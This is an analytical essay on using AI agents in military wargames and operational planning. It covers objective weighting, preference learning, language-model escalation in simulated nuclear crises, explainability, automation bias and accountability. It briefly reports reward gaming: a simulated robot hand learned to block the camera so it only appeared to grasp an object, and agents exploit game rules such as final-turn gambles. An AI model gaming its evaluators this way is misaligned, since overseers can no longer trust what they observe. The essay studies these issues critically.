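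Goodman and colleagues consider AI agents particularly prone to this unless the reward is carefully specified. Designers can award points for the remaining force and its position, although doing so adds more weights that nobody has stated. They can also make the end unpredictable. For example, if each day after the fourth has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the agent cannot predict which turn will be last and has to keep some of its force in reserve.

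An agent can also fail when its orders change. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a player who is trying to take a strategic location and is told to fall back and reinforce elsewhere. An agent trained with rewards only for taking that location will keep attacking it. Search works better here because the staff can change the scoring and run the search again, provided the simulator is fast and can be copied.

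Designers can also make the weights an input to the policy. They would draw *w* at random between 0 and 10 for each practice battle and give the agent the value. The staff could then set *w* on the day, and the agent would already be trained to fight with that weight. This takes more training, and it works only for aims that have a term in the score. If the new order is to keep the bridge open for refugees and the score has no term for that, the staff have no weight to adjust. None of the game environments that Goodman and colleagues compared varied the objective.

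### Keeping the aims separate

Instead of relying on weights chosen in advance, a program can present several plans that each make a different trade-off between the aims. One plan is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan beats in this way form the *Pareto front*. Plans A and B are both on it, but a plan that takes 4 days with 250 casualties is not, because B is just as fast and loses fewer people. Goodman and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which one policy minimises casualties and fuel use while another destroys as much of the enemy as it can with less concern for either.

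The front can include good plans that would not come first under any choice of weights. Suppose plan D takes 3 days with 300 casualties, so it scores 850 − 300*w*. Plan A beats it whenever *w* is below 0.5, and B beats it whenever *w* is above 0.25, so D never comes first. But a commander who must have the bridge by the third day, and wants as few casualties as possible within that limit, should choose D, because a weighted sum cannot represent a deadline.

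With more aims, the front becomes too long to read. If 1,000 plans vary at random on unrelated aims, about 7 of them are on the front with two aims and about 157 with five. Real aims are often related, so the number may be smaller, but the staff still has to choose among the plans on the front.

*MAP-Elites*, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, searches for variety directly. For the river, the designers might pick two features of a plan, such as the share of the force that crosses upstream and the hour of the main attack, and divide each into ten bands, giving a grid of 100 cells. The program makes a small change to a stored plan, simulates the result and finds the cell where it belongs. It keeps the new plan if it scores better than the one already there. The staff gets the best plan found for each combination, including a late attack almost entirely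 upstream that a search for the highest score alone would have discarded. Robotics researchers used the method to store thousands of gaits for a six-legged robot, which could then find, in under two minutes, a way to walk with a damaged leg.

This suits Dstl's hope of discovering tactics better than training one champion would. But choosing which plan to keep in each cell still requires a score, and therefore *w*. Someone also has to choose the two features, and filling the grid could take years with a slow simulator.

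### Learning the aim from officers

If commanders will not say how heavily to weigh casualties, a program can try to infer the weight from what they do, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. If an officer picks B over A, and a day's delay subtracts 50 points, then *w* must be above 1/3. If the officer thinks a day's delay should subtract 200 points, *w* must be above 4/3. The officer may also have picked B because A's two-day estimate looked optimistic, in which case the choice is not evidence of how the officer weighs casualties. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero for everything, under which every choice is equally good.

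Asking officers to compare plans gives cleaner evidence. In *preference-based reinforcement learning*, people see pairs of outcomes and say which is better, and a network learns a reward that accounts for their answers. Designers commonly assume that someone prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the learned rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%, so the method tolerates some inconsistent answers. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Nobody had to write down what a backflip is.

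If *w* lies between 0 and 8, six well-chosen and consistent answers can narrow it to a range of 0.125. But officers may disagree. If one officer's answers imply *w* = 0.2 and another's imply *w* = 1, an agent that uses the average, 0.6, will choose plan B, which the first officer thinks is wrong. The program learns the preferences of the people it asks, who may not be responsible for the decision. A corps commander might want the bridge sooner because another division is waiting to cross, and a defence minister might give casualties more weight than either officer.

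People can also judge only what they can see. In the 2017 research, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Officers comparing plans could similarly prefer one that looks tidy on a staff map, because the map doesn't show its political consequences.

### Would better forecasts settle it?

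Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that human judgement becomes more valuable as machine learning makes prediction cheaper. They break a decision down into data about the situation, a prediction from those data, a judgement and an action. Georgia Tech's account of the article defines judgement as working out the best way to act in line with goals and values. When something becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, and prediction is useless without data and judgement.

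In the bridge example, suppose that the right weight for a casualty is *w* = 1, so that A is worth 500 points and B is worth 700. A staff that cannot forecast casualties cannot tell the plans apart, so whatever *w* it uses, it picks the better plan half the time and averages 600. With perfect forecasts, a staff that uses *w* = 1 picks B and gets 700, while a staff that uses *w* = 0.2 picks A and gets 500. Perfect forecasts therefore raise the advantage of using the right *w* from zero to 200 points, but they leave a staff with the wrong *w* 100 points worse off than having no forecast.

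Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that war will supply data as good or judgement as clear as business does. They expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex organisations, and the result to be uncertainty, friction and controversy rather than quick robotic wars. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier version of the argument, they call human judgement both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. An enemy that cannot beat the prediction software may try to divide the people who decide what it is for.

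One reply is that judgement can also be predicted. If an officer always prefers B to A on the same terms, software can learn this and choose B next time. That works for routine choices that officers have faced many times, but not for one they have never faced, such as a choice between a bridge and a neighbour's neutrality. Another is that people can make the judgement in advance. The crew of a warship decides beforehand when its close-in gun may fire at an incoming missile, because nobody would have time to decide during the attack. This is consistent with Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, since a person still makes the judgement, but it leaves the commander on the spot with less to do than their conclusion suggests.

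A third, stronger reply is that people may not ask for human judgement even though it has become more valuable. A commander under time pressure may accept the software's default *w*, in which case a programmer has made the judgement without knowing it.

### What language models do with a stated aim

A staff can tell a language model in words to take the crossing with acceptable casualties, and it will produce a plan without anyone assigning victory points or writing a formula. But the plan still trades days against casualties at some rate. Recent experiments with simulated nuclear crises show that how a language model makes such trades can depend heavily on how people word the aim and set up the game.

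In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. At nuclear levels, chance sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

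In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The one exception was a 40-turn game with no deadline in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between settings. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one, and its win rate was 0% without a deadline and 75% with one.

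Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder for a model to learn than escalation, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A side that conceded while its opponent advanced lost territory. Another rule cut the territorial value of threats against cities until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon. It was meant to preserve the distinction between threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them, but it also rewarded using them.

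The written scenarios also pushed the models in this direction. In one, the side with more territory on turn 15 won everything. In another, each model was told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Half the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline, much as the last-turn effect would predict. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions against extrapolating from such extreme scenarios and notes that Payne did not use the companies' strongest models. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effects are hard to separate.

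League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, got a different result. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. At first the players set their own aims, and they held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. When the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

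League and Dawson propose that the aims set by the game, rather than the models' dispositions, drive escalation. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell the two explanations apart. With three runs, for example, seeing no nuclear use would rule out only a true rate above about 63%. Unlike the players in Payne's games, theirs had no specified goals at first and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. Their before-and-after comparison is more informative, because the players wrote their own moves in all three versions.

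*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes Payne's results to the models' training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war. This would make the models tend to escalate whatever aim they are given. It does not easily explain why League and Dawson's players held back twice, but the differences between models in Payne's games suggest that behavior depends on more than the aim. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game it played against another model and Claude won every one, although both played the same two countries under the same rules.

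*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) supports both explanations. It put language models into a dispute between allies over Greenland and measured how often they chose military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or withdrawal from the alliance. Framing the crisis in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. The models also differed on the same measure, with Kimi K2.6 escalating the most and Claude Opus 4.7 the least.

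An experiment could separate the explanations by giving players an explicit aim in half the games and, within each half, a list of moves in some games and free choice in the rest. If an explicit aim raised nuclear use from 20% to 80%, about ten games in each of the four groups would usually be enough to detect it. League and Dawson say that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours. They also warn that running one model a thousand times only measures that model's bias more precisely, so the experiment would need several models.

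A brigade staff could run a similar check on the bridge by repeatedly offering the model plans A and B, raising A's casualties from 100 upwards, and noting where the model switches to B. If it switches at 250, it is accepting 150 extra casualties to save two days, which corresponds to *w* = 2/3. The staff could then reword the order, replacing "acceptable casualties" with "minimal casualties" or adding that the corps commander is impatient, and measure how far the switching point moves. If it moves from 250 to 600, the staff's change of wording has lowered the weight on a casualty from 2/3 of a point to 1/5.

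## Can commanders understand and trust a plan that a machine recommends?

Suppose the first company is across the river and has to take a hill that an enemy platoon holds. It can attack up the open slope, or go round the right flank across fields or the left flank through a wood. A planning agent recommends the left. The company commander may want to know why the agent chose that route and when the attack would fail. If the company walks into an ambush, someone will have to answer for it. The commander also has to be willing to use the plan.

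People often call all four of these demands "trust", but any one can be met without the others. Gunners know when a firing table will be inaccurate without being able to derive it. A software engineer may know exactly why the agent preferred the left but bear no responsibility for the attack. The commander who signs the order is responsible for it, even if they were told little about the reasons for it. Drivers may willingly follow a satnav without knowing that its map is out of date.

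### Does a plan need an explanation?

Goodman and colleagues called explainability "desirable rather than essential" in wargames, where explanations would help analysts decide what forces to buy. An analyst who wonders whether the agent attacked a ship because of a weapon on board can remove the weapon and play again. When an agent plays the enemy, its moves need no explanation, since a real enemy would not explain its own.

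The best argument for extending this view to real operations is that testing is better evidence than a stated reason. If a plan succeeds in 900 of 1,000 varied and realistic battles, a persuasive explanation adds little, and bad plans can have persuasive explanations. Commanders already act on the hunches of experienced officers who cannot fully explain them. Refusing an unexplained plan can also lead to more deaths if the alternative is worse. At a 2025 event, industry figures and a retired senior British Army officer claimed that deploying AI was an ethical imperative, according to Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*.

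*A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper on UK defence, describes combat decisions as "high regret" if they go wrong, so any machine that makes them must earn a high degree of trust and be interpretable. If the machine explains its plan, a commander can also use knowledge the machine lacks to find problems that a high success rate in simulation would not reveal. For example, if the agent chose the left because a wood there gives cover, a commander who knows that shelling flattened the wood yesterday can reject the plan.

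The law of war supports part of this case. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must also call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who is told only to go left cannot make that comparison. It requires facts about the attack, such as who lives beside the wood and what the supporting artillery will hit, but it does not obviously require an account of the neural network's calculations.

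Official policies set broad expectations for how well people should understand military AI. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes "explainability and traceability" among its six principles. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. A US-led political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training so that personnel "sufficiently understand" what their systems can and cannot do. The words "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave open how much a company commander must understand about a plan that a machine recommends.

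### Questioning the agent

If an agent's policy assigns a probability of 80% to attacking on the left flank, it would choose that attack 80% of the time in the same situation. This figure doesn't directly measure the chance that the attack will succeed.

A *saliency map* shows how strongly each input affects the network's choice. One way to make the map is to hide the inputs one at a time. Suppose that hiding the bridge lowers the probability of going left from 80% to 79%, hiding the wood lowers it to 75%, and hiding a reported missile team on the right lowers it to 30%. The missile team has the largest effect, so the commander knows which report to check again.

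The map does not show what the network has learned about missile teams. If missile teams usually stood beside minefields in training, the policy may be avoiding the mines. If two reports describe the same team, hiding either one may change nothing, so the map will make both look unimportant. In 2020, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested explanations that researchers had drawn from saliency maps of Atari agents. Their experiments often failed to support the explanations, and they concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

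A more direct test, which researchers call a *counterfactual*, is to change one input and see whether the decision changes. For example, the staff could replace the missile team with a machine-gun team. If the agent then goes right, the commander knows to reconsider the route if the missile team leaves. But the staff has to think of the right change, and with 20 yes-or-no facts about the situation, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. The test also shows only what the choice depends on, so an agent can respond sensibly to every change and still recommend a bad attack.

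If the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, the staff can read out the options it considered, how often it tried each one and the average result. For the hill, the record of 8,000 simulations might look like this:

| Option | Simulations | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Left through the wood | 5,200 | 71% |
| Right across the fields | 1,900 | 64% |
| Wait until dark | 600 | 58% |
| Straight up the slope | 300 | 41% |

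The commander can see that the right flank was a serious alternative, and can ask why nobody considered a smokescreen. The seven-point gap is too large to be luck within the simulator, but 10-point errors in the combat model's estimates could reverse the order. The frontal attack did badly at first and got only 300 simulations, which may not have been enough to find a follow-up that would make it work. An agent that acts directly from its policy, as AlphaStar did, produces no such record of alternatives.

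The staff can also replay simulated futures, which Goodman and colleagues consider a partial way to explain decisions. Suppose that the company goes left in 1,000 simulations and fails in 290. In 190 of the failures, artillery hits it as it crosses a lane between the wood and the hill. The commander can then plan smoke for the lane, which could raise the success rate from 71% to at most 90%. Replays come closest to showing when a plan would fail, and an officer needs no knowledge of neural networks to judge whether the simulated enemy behaves believably. But the replays will not show a danger that the simulator leaves out.

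Some agents are easier to interpret from the start. Hand-written scripts are easy to inspect, so if an agent chooses among scripts, a commander can at least see which tactic it chose. Goodman and colleagues also mention decision trees, which are chains of if-then rules that researchers have used to teach people how to play a game. One rule might be to go left if there are missiles on the right and cover on the left. If engineers fit such a tree to imitate a neural network, however, the two may disagree in the unusual cases where the commander most wants an explanation. A language model can explain its plan in plain English, but the explanation may not match how it produced the plan.

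### Machine plans against human plans

All these checks take time, and the software can produce plans far faster than people can examine them. In 2025, in the second of the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, people and software matched aircraft and weapons to targets. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said that not all the machine plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather.

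The official account was more enthusiastic, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* points out. Deb Henley, who writes for the Air Force wing that hosts the experiments, reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. The two accounts are compatible if the people also made many mistakes.

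Henley adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 recommendations would be invalid, and an officer would need 50 hours to check them all at 30 seconds each. In practice, officers would look at a few near the top of the list and rely on the software's ranking for the rest.

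In the third experiment, in September 2025, seven teams of developers worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

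Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data and rewritten the narrative parts for its software beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

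The experiment is therefore good evidence that software can outperform hurried people on unfamiliar problems when someone has prepared the data, but weaker evidence about an experienced staff with several hours to plan. The 97% is the result for the best of several tools, and neither account gives the other tools' results or the criteria for a valid plan. The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example of a subtle error, and human organisers announced its effects.

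In a follow-up in 2026, operators used several of the tools together. One captain said that a task used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that the tool let them finish five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). That leaves about ten minutes per task, including any checking. The operators served as expert evaluators, and the developers sat behind them to fix the problems they found. A headquarters at war is likely to have a much worse arrangement for catching errors. None of these accounts includes how often operators accepted a bad recommendation.

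### Relying on advice too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. On the left flank, the staff might make an error of omission by overlooking a minefield because the software gave no warning. Or they might make an error of commission by sending the company into the wood because the software still recommends that route, even after a patrol has reported mines there. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it has proved more reliable than the alternative.

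Aversion can also be deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted its own mistaken judgement.

Better software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Suppose that officers are suspicious of a tool whose plans are valid 70% of the time, and catch 80% of the bad ones, so that 6 bad plans in every 100 get through. Officers using a tool whose plans are valid 97% of the time might relax and catch only 20% of the bad ones, but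 only about 2 would get through, so the better tool is still safer. But if the enemy does something new, the better tool's validity falls to 70%, and the officers remain relaxed, 24 bad plans get through.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether military training helps people trust an algorithm appropriately. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified targets in a survey scenario, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately and were less prone to bias.

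This is encouraging, but the researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of the 529 the course director invited. The median cadet spent 12 minutes on the survey, with no commander waiting and no lives at risk. Less reassuringly, Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* relays a Bloomberg report from the US war against Iran, in which officials said that some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, their targeting system. The officials' remark does not establish how common this was. Since the strike at Minab, Maven's developer has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to rule it out.

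No one yet knows how years of machine advice affect a staff's own ability to plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the effect of the US Army's generative AI tools on thinking and decision-making as unexplored.

### A partner that people cannot read

Good results alone do not make people willing to work with an agent. Researchers have studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players give one another a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25.

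Agents that learn Hanabi by self-play develop conventions that other players don't understand. For example, two copies of an agent might use a hint about red cards to mean "discard your oldest card". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that when agents from separate training runs played together, they scored only slightly more than zero.

In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory published an experiment in which 29 people played a cooperative game with two kinds of software partner, without being told which was which. SmartBot followed rules based on human conventions, while Other-Play had learned the game by a method meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred the rule-based partner on nearly every measure, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood its play.

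Judged by scores alone, the partners were equal. Few officers would keep using a tool whose suggestions baffled them, however well it scored. The Hanabi players had some reason for their preference, since a partner who misreads a hint can spoil the next move. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports a best average score of 15 for rule-based agents playing with people, against 17 for pairs of people on an online site, so even the preferred kind of partner had room to improve.

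Later work tries to predict or measure these reactions. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) first had AI agents play one another to look for measurements that might predict which partners people would like. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had 94 people play two games each with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, to help develop questionnaires about cooperation. An army could use such questionnaires to find out whether officers are likely to use a tool, but not whether they should.

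### Who answers for the left flank?

If the company is ambushed in the wood, responsibility may be hard to assign. The company commander gave the order, but the brigade approved the tool, a contractor wrote it, and other people chose its combat data and connected it to the headquarters' systems. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a study of UK battlefield command, draws on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It identifies legal accountability and the role of private companies as key issues, and predicts that AI will change command posts and even military identity.

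Company ownership of planning software can make it harder for officers to explain the plans they are accountable for. The firms in the second Air Force experiment kept the intellectual property in their tools. An officer who has to justify a plan may have no right to inspect the software that produced it unless a contract grants that right.

A log can help an inquiry by recording the software version, the data, the options on the screen and how long the commander took. But if the log shows that the commander approved the left-flank plan after four seconds, it also shows that nobody had time to assess it. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that Maven could let small teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that rate, one person making every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

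Australian targeting doctrine does not yet settle what standard a soldier should meet when an ally's AI makes a recommendation and the soldier has only seconds to authorise it, a question raised on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate answer because the technology is so widespread and fast-moving.

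Armies could instead hold people responsible for decisions they have time to make, such as which tasks to give the software, what data it uses and when officers must stop using it. The UK Ministry of Defence already has Responsible AI Senior Officers, whose 2025 report is *Laying the Groundwork*. This approach works only if enough qualified people remain to check the software's plans. The case study *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* lists freeing up several staff posts as one benefit of a system that recommends plans, but the officers in those posts might have been the ones who noticed that the wood was gone.

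### Three crossings are not a track record

Commanders could do without explanations if they had a long enough record of results. OpenAI Five's public matches produced thousands of results in four days, each with a clear winner. But a brigade might cross a defended river only three times in a war. Even if all three crossings succeed, the true success rate could be as low as about 37%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence level that the tool's plans work at least 90% of the time would take 29 successes in a row, and showing 99% would take 299.

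At seven large exercises a year, with one crossing in each, 29 successes would take more than four years. By then, the developers would have updated the software and the enemy would have changed its weapons, so the early results would count for less. Results from operations are harder to interpret than results from games, because the commander may have altered the plan, the enemy may have blundered, and nobody will know how the option on the right flank would have turned out.

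Some critics think no record would be long enough. Hunter and Bowen, in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that machine learning generalises from past cases, which is *induction*, while command requires *abduction*, or working out the best explanation of the current situation. If the platoon on the hill suddenly stops firing, it may have run out of ammunition, withdrawn or set a trap. They say that more data or computing power would not overcome this limit. Their objection applies best to a policy that has only learned from earlier battles. A program that simulates each possible explanation is not simply generalising, although someone has to make sure that the trap is among those it simulates.

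Commanders can build trust faster in the parts of a plan that produce frequent results. The software may forecast how long a march will take, how much fuel it will use and whether a drone will spot a parked lorry, and a staff could check 200 such forecasts in one exercise. If the software gave each forecast a 90% chance of being right, about 180 should be. If only 150 are, the staff knows to treat its probabilities as too high. But a plan that needs 20 independent parts to go right, each with a 95% chance, succeeds only 36% of the time. On a battlefield the parts are not independent, because an enemy who finds a company hidden in a wood can upset several of them at once.

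## Does an agent that plays to win serve the purpose of a wargame?

People usually organise wargames to get results such as better-trained officers or a list of a plan's weak points, rather than a plan that works. They make the players compete because competition is a good way to get these results, so an agent that can only win may be of little use to them.

### What the organisers want

The Ministry of Defence's handbook divides wargames into those that train people, those that test plans and those that inform senior decisions, for example about new technology. The purpose of a training game is for the players to learn. Suppose an instructor wants students to practise reorganising after a dawn counter-attack at the river. If a Red agent wins by midnight, the game ends before the students can practise this.

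The US Naval War College repeatedly gamed a war with Japan before it began. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in 1950 that officers had fought it there in so many ways that nothing in the real war surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. According to the handbook, frequent games also prepared senior officers for rapid and often adverse changes. These benefits came from playing many varied games, regardless of who won.

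A planning game is supposed to reveal problems. Germany won Grierson's 1905 game, but the British changed their plans because the game revealed a shortage of ships. In a game about a new weapon, the organisers want to learn how soldiers might use it. In a purchasing game, they want to know how much the result changes when they swap one missile for another, so winning matters only as a way to compare the missiles. Other games are meant to show how people decide. If a player loses a bridge because she refuses to shell a town, her refusal is the kind of decision the organisers wanted to learn about.

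One game rarely serves all these aims well. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers to choose between giving commanders practice in making decisions and giving them information to base decisions on. In the framework used by the UK's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, the data that analysts need determine the game's design.

Two essays in the *Naval War College Review* are standard accounts of why games teach. Robert Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) examines when the knowledge gained from a game is sound, and warns that some of it comes from the way the game was built. Peter Perla and Ed McGrady's *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) attributes the power of games to the players' involvement in the story, which makes them absorb the experience for good or ill. Replacing the players with an agent therefore removes the people who would have absorbed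 that experience.

### Playing the game instead of the problem

Goodman and colleagues warn that people in wargames tend to "play the game" instead of "playing the problem". Someone who plays the problem does what would make sense in the real situation, while someone who plays the game does whatever the rules reward. Players who gamble everything on the last turn are playing the game, and so was Lenat's Eurisko with its fleet.

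Many wargames also need a *credible* opponent, one that obeys the orders, procedures and limits of the side it represents. For example, if Red's battalion has orders to hold a riverbank, an agent that withdraws it to a better position on the first night prepares Blue's staff for behavior they shouldn't expect from the real force.

An optimal Red can even hide the difference between Blue's plans, so that a staff testing them against it learns nothing about which to choose. In the earlier table of Blue's chances at the bridge and upstream, both plans succeed 50% of the time against the optimal Red. If one plan did better, Blue would always use it, so the optimal Red adjusts its defence until both do equally well.

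Suppose that Red's doctrine leads its commanders to defend bridges nine times in ten. By the same table, the attack on the bridge then succeeds 36% of the time and the upstream crossing 64%, so the credible Red gives the staff a reason to cross upstream, as long as Red does not guess the choice. A staff can therefore use the credible opponent to estimate what will probably happen and the optimal one to find out how badly things could go.

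techUK's *AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support tool* (2024), a guest post for the British technology trade body, proposes using AI opponents to show planners both the "likely and possible" responses of an enemy. Training a Red agent to beat Blue produces possible responses. To say which are likely, developers need evidence about the actual enemy.

### Building in the enemy's habits

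The simplest way to make an agent follow doctrine is to remove the orders that doctrine forbids. For example, if Red's doctrine forbids artillery fire within 500 metres of its own troops, the program deletes those options before the agent chooses. Goodman and colleagues consider this feasible wherever someone can define the doctrine in terms of the game's moves. A safety distance is easy to define this way, but an instruction such as "seize the initiative" is hard. Developers can express some broader habits through the reward. Learning a doctrine only by watching people play is much harder, and the shortage of recorded decisions adds to the difficulty.

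Real enemies also make mistakes, which doctrine doesn't cover. *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation* (Davis, 1988) describes a large RAND program that combined hand-written rules with a conventional simulation to analyse military strategy, a field with no acknowledged experts and no experimental data. Davis discusses using such models to represent *bounded rationality*, the idea that people decide with limited time, information and attention, and often settle for an option that seems good enough.

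Davis and Bracken's call for AI that accounts for an adversary's false impressions applies to simulated agents as well as human players. Suppose Red's leader wrongly believes Blue is about to strike, and so attacks first. An agent playing Red that had learned the equilibrium of an accurately specified game would not make that mistake, so playing against it would not prepare Blue's staff for such an attack. Davis and Bracken also discuss families of models, simulations and wargames, which let analysts use different tools for different parts of the problem. They want the tools to allow for wars that someone meaningfully wins as well as catastrophes.

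### Which wargames suit an agent

Goodman and colleagues sorted military wargames by purpose and judged how well the AI of 2020 could serve each type.

| Type of wargame | What happens in it | Prospects for AI players |
|---|---|---|
| Planned force testing | Tens or hundreds of people in several headquarters test a whole force, including its logistics and diplomacy | Out of reach |
| Plan variation testing | Players repeat one plan to examine its main turning points | Partly feasible |
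| Concept and force development | Players look for ways to use a new capability | Best fit |
| Procurement | Players compare a few equipment options under tightly controlled conditions | Feasible if developers can code the doctrine |

One proposed general rule is that AI suits a wargame better when the scenario is smaller and has less need for a strategic master plan. Planned force testing uses large scenarios that need such a plan, and its many headquarters also have to communicate with one another.

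In plan variation testing, the difficulty depends on what the agent controls. The easiest job is moving individual units while a person makes the strategic decisions, which spares experts the details. Even this needs care, because simple route-finding software has sent units straight to their destinations without regard for cover. Controlling a whole side with one fixed objective is harder, at most about as hard as playing Dota 2 or StarCraft II. Building an agent that takes new orders during the game is harder still, and Goodman and colleagues ruled out one that could also discuss those orders.

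The organisers may also want to know where a plan breaks down. The agent then has to follow the plan unless it gains by departing from it. Suppose the agent earns 1,000 points for victory and loses 10 for each departure from the plan. It then departs only when this raises its chance of winning by more than one percentage point. If it departs in 700 of 1,000 runs when the engineers reach the river, the staff knows which part of the plan to re-examine.

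Concept development suits agents because the organisers welcome odd strategies and nobody has to teach the agent a doctrine first. MAP-Elites can supply a variety of plans, as can *niching*, in which competing strategies share the points for beating an opponent. Suppose nine attack plans beat only defence A and a tenth beats only defence B. Each of the nine gets a ninth of a point, while the tenth gets a whole point and survives into the next round of training. Counting victories alone would rate all ten equally. The difficulty comes at the end, when analysts have to work out why a strange plan succeeded and whether it would succeed outside the simulator.

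Analysts need more control over the agent when they use it for procurement decisions. Suppose an army is choosing whether to buy a new missile. Goodman and colleagues say analysts should ideally change the equipment alone, then the doctrine alone, then both. The new missile and new tactics might each add nothing alone but together raise the success rate from 50% to 55%. If developers simply retrain the agent after adding the missile, its tactics change too, and nobody can tell which change made the difference. The agent's usefulness for procurement therefore depends on coding the doctrine, because only then can analysts hold it constant.

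### What thousands of runs can answer

The procurement example also shows that automated play can provide far more runs than human games can. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,600 runs of each combination, or 6,400 for all four. If a run takes an hour, 100 machines can finish in less than three days, while officers playing three games a year would need more than 2,000 years.

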